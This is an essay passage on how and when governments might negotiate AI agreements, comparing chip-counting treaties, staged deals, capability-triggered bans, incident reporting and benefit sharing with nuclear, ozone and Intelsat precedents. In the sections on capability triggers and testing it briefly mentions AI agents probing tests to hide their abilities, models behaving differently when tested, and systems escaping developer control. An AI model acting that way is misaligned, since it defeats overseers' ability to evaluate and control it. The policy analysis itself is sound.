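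The historical record supports part of this. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspectors, but it stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere under a treaty that the United States could check from outside. These cases support rules that outsiders can check more than they support having no rules. Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence also shows that denying chips to a rival is difficult. They cite a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and reports of Chinese organisations seeking the same chips through cloud services. A government would need to know where the chips are to enforce either export controls or a treaty.

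### Agreements in stages

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that relies on counting chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it soon. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

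Inspectors could enforce such a limit because a large run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 H100s, leading Nvidia chips that cost roughly 30,000 dollars each in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building.

Scher and colleagues know that governments are not ready to sign this agreement, so they also sketch a path towards it, as an illustration and not a recommendation. The United States and China would start by renouncing certain uses of AI and promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. Then they would set up secure channels, send each other confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test inspection methods on each other only after these steps, and other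 countries would join later.

Each stage would test the other side's good faith before the next one required more. The two governments have agreed to a channel but have not promised to announce their training runs. This approach takes time, and the draft warns that chips will spread to more places and that AI may start to speed up its own development, both of which would make inspection harder. Governments that proceed this cautiously could start negotiating limits only after those limits had become impossible to verify.

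### Deciding later when limits end

A government may hesitate to accept a limit if it cannot see how the limit would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes reversing the order of the ozone treaties, in which states agreed to do research in 1985 and added limits in 1987. Limits on AI training would apply from the start, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end.

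Any condition for ending the limits could go wrong. If the members chose a test, a company that wanted to end the limits might aim to pass it without making its AI much safer. If they chose a period without serious incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. A fixed end date is the easiest to check, but companies could spend the time until then preparing to race again the day after.

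The same proposal would let a country leave with four months' notice, because that is about how quickly the fastest builders have put up a large data centre. A member could then respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, and the departing country must give up or destroy its large AI chip clusters. Governments would find the shorter notice period easier to accept, but a limit that a country can abandon in four months reassures its rivals less.

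### Commitments triggered by a measured capability

Governments could also commit now to measures that would apply only if AI gains a certain ability, such as copying itself or carrying out serious cyberattacks without human help. Many companies' voluntary safety policies already work this way.

In the earlier two-country example, neither country would sign an immediate ban because the danger was too unlikely to make one worthwhile. A ban that took effect only if tests confirmed the danger would leave each country 16 better off in that case and no worse off otherwise, so both should sign it even if they disagree about how likely the danger is.

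Keeping the promise could be harder. If lock-in had by then made the ban do more harm than it prevented, each country would want to break it. The rule would also restrain the leading country first, because its models would probably be the first to reach the threshold. The tests also have to be reliable, but the attack on Hugging Face suggests that AI agents may try to find out how a test works, and an agent that succeeds may be able to hide what it can do.

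Members of an agreement could also use measurement to adjust a limit on training. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal maximum would produce a model that would take 27 times the limit to train today. The draft treaty would therefore have a technical body test models trained within the limit, so that members could tighten the limit if the models became too capable.

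### Intelsat's interim agreements

Countries can start on temporary terms, as they did with the satellite network Intelsat. The United States and its allies reached interim agreements in 1964, within two years of the American law that created a company to build the system, according to MacAskill and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If a dispute over matters such as budgets or launches lasted more than 60 days, another 8.5 per cent was enough, which Canada, Japan and Australia could together provide without European votes.

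In exchange for control, the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the vote at 40 per cent, and the American company lost its role as manager. Both sides had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms for a few years. The United States cared most about the early choice of satellite because it wanted a system that would also serve developing countries.

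If the leading country expects its advantage in AI to grow, it has less reason to make such a promise. Intelsat was also an agreement among allies. The United States kept the negotiations out of the United Nations partly because it feared the Soviet Union would delay them, and the Soviet Union later launched a small rival network. The precedent is therefore more useful for an AI project that the United States might run with Europe and Japan than for a deal with China.

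Even among allies, some choices are hard to make temporary. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* bases a detailed proposal on Intelsat and tries to avoid locking in major decisions. But it also says that most of the benefit would come from giving a single project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice. Members might find that monopoly very hard to undo.

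### Five agreements, five answers

The right time to negotiate depends on what the agreement would limit. The table matches five kinds of AI agreement with the closest earlier cases.

| Agreement | Unknown that matters most | Nearest earlier case | When it looks easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Cost of restraint | Chernobyl notification convention, 1986 | Now |
| Testing before release | Danger | Recombinant DNA rules, 1975 | Methods now, pass marks later |
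| Bans on specific uses | Cost of restraint | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Now, before armed forces depend on the use |
| Limits on training | Danger | Atomic control, 1946 | Later, but harder to verify |
| Sharing of benefits | Distribution | Claims to the Moon, 1967, and seabed mining, 1982 | Now, if the share is small and clearly defined |

### Notice of incidents

A promise to report accidents requires little sacrifice, so governments can make it early. The convention that followed Chernobyl is the closest precedent, but radioactive fallout crosses borders, so other countries can detect an accident that a government tries to hide. If an AI system escapes control inside a company's own network, other countries may never find out, so a government risks less by staying silent. A report could also reveal a secret, such as a new model's ability to break through a particular kind of computer defence.

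A narrow definition would help with both problems. The two governments could begin with incidents in which an AI system acts outside its developer's control on computers in the other country, since the victim might notice those anyway. Agreeing on this should be easier now, while neither government is publicly defending itself over such an incident, than after one of them has to decide whether its own accident fits the definition.

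### Testing before release

Nobody can yet say which test result proves that a model is too dangerous to release. Biologists faced similar ignorance at Asilomar in 1975, so they matched precautions to the estimated risk and revised them as they learned more. That approach would suit AI, and a country can adopt it at home without trusting other countries.

The comparison with recombinant DNA research makes AI testing look easier than it is. An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, which a bacterium does not. The biologists gave up a few months of work, while a company that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor. The National Institutes of Health could also enforce its rules by withholding grants, but AI companies get their money from investors.

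*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China. The study found that the countries needed more trust to share more complex technologies, because explaining them could expose sensitive information. American and Chinese officials could therefore probably compare general testing methods now, as they planned to in November. Letting each other examine unreleased models would be much harder. A shared pass mark should wait until test results reliably predict what a model does after release.

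### Bans on specific uses

A use of a technology is easiest to ban before anybody depends on that use. Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded one. Like that ban, a rule on AI could prohibit a purpose, so that better models would not make the rule obsolete.

The ban on blinding lasers is a misleading guide to verifying AI agreements. An inspector can examine a laser's design for clues to its purpose, but the same AI model can serve a hospital or an army without any visible change. The ban also covered a weapon few generals wanted. For AI uses that might decide a war, the 1899 ban on gas shells is a better guide, and armies broke it in the First World War.

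It is already late to negotiate over some uses of AI. Dodge and Hochberg cite an Anthropic report that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Governments would give up a useful tool if they banned all AI-assisted hacking. They would give up less by banning attacks on power grids or hospitals, and each country has its own to protect. The other nuclear powers could also join the American and Chinese promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

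### Limits on training

General limits on training are the hardest to agree on now because they would be expensive for companies and investors, and no substitute is in sight. Governments are likely to accept that cost only if the danger becomes much clearer. Scher and colleagues think the danger already justifies the cost, since they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, but governments have not acted as if they agree.

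The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the closest case to an AI agreement because it too relied on an international body to inspect a technology with peaceful and military uses. Its failure makes the question of who goes first look harder than it is for AI. The Soviet Union had no bomb and would have had to open its territory while the United States kept its weapons. The United States and China are only months apart in AI, and both could stop large training runs on the same day.

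Inspection would still be difficult. The draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, while Khrushchev would accept only two or three a year. A council must unanimously approve each inspection, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto in 1946. As a last resort, members could sabotage or even attack a forbidden AI project in another country, which would make many governments reluctant to sign.

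The review of nuclear analogies cites Boudreaux's argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in restraint. On that view, a limit on AI training would also have to wait, perhaps until a disaster frightened both countries.

But by then it may be harder to find all the chips. Governments can start preparing now by recording where large clusters are and developing ways to check what they are used for, without yet agreeing to limit anything. The quick agreements after the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl used ideas that already existed. If a crisis makes governments willing to limit training before anyone has a tested way to verify the limits, they will probably settle for a weaker agreement.

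### Sharing of benefits

Distribution matters most for deals about sharing. One kind is a bargain between the United States and China, like Forethought's example. The closest precedent is the 1967 ban on claiming the Moon, which both superpowers accepted when either could still have lost the race to land there. The comparison is too optimistic, because winning a race to superintelligence might give a country the power to ignore everyone else, which landing on the Moon did not give the United States.

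An American lead of some months does not obviously put China's chances of winning below 8 per cent. But officials in both capitals will act on what they believe about those chances, and a government that feels sure of winning will not sign. This bargain gets harder to reach as the lead becomes clearer, so it is better to negotiate it early, if it can be reached at all.

The other kind of deal would share gains with countries that have no leading AI companies. The seabed rules of 1982 are a warning, because the leading industrial countries rejected them. But the comparison may be too gloomy. MacAskill and Hadshar point out in the Intelsat paper that if the gains are enormous, even a small fraction is worth a great deal to the countries that receive it.

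Those countries could also offer something in return. The review of nuclear analogies describes a "Chips for Peace" plan, in which participating countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely, and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stayed out. Dodge and Hochberg would object that this repeats Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that spread civil nuclear technology, some of which ended up helping weapons programmes. Sharing money or access to AI services, instead of chips, would reduce that risk. The ozone fund similarly paid for equipment whose cost both sides could estimate.

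A promise to share future gains is easiest for the leading countries to make while the gains are hypothetical. The Moon Agreement shows that those countries may still refuse if they cannot tell how much they are promising, so they are more likely to accept a small fixed percentage than a general duty to share fairly.
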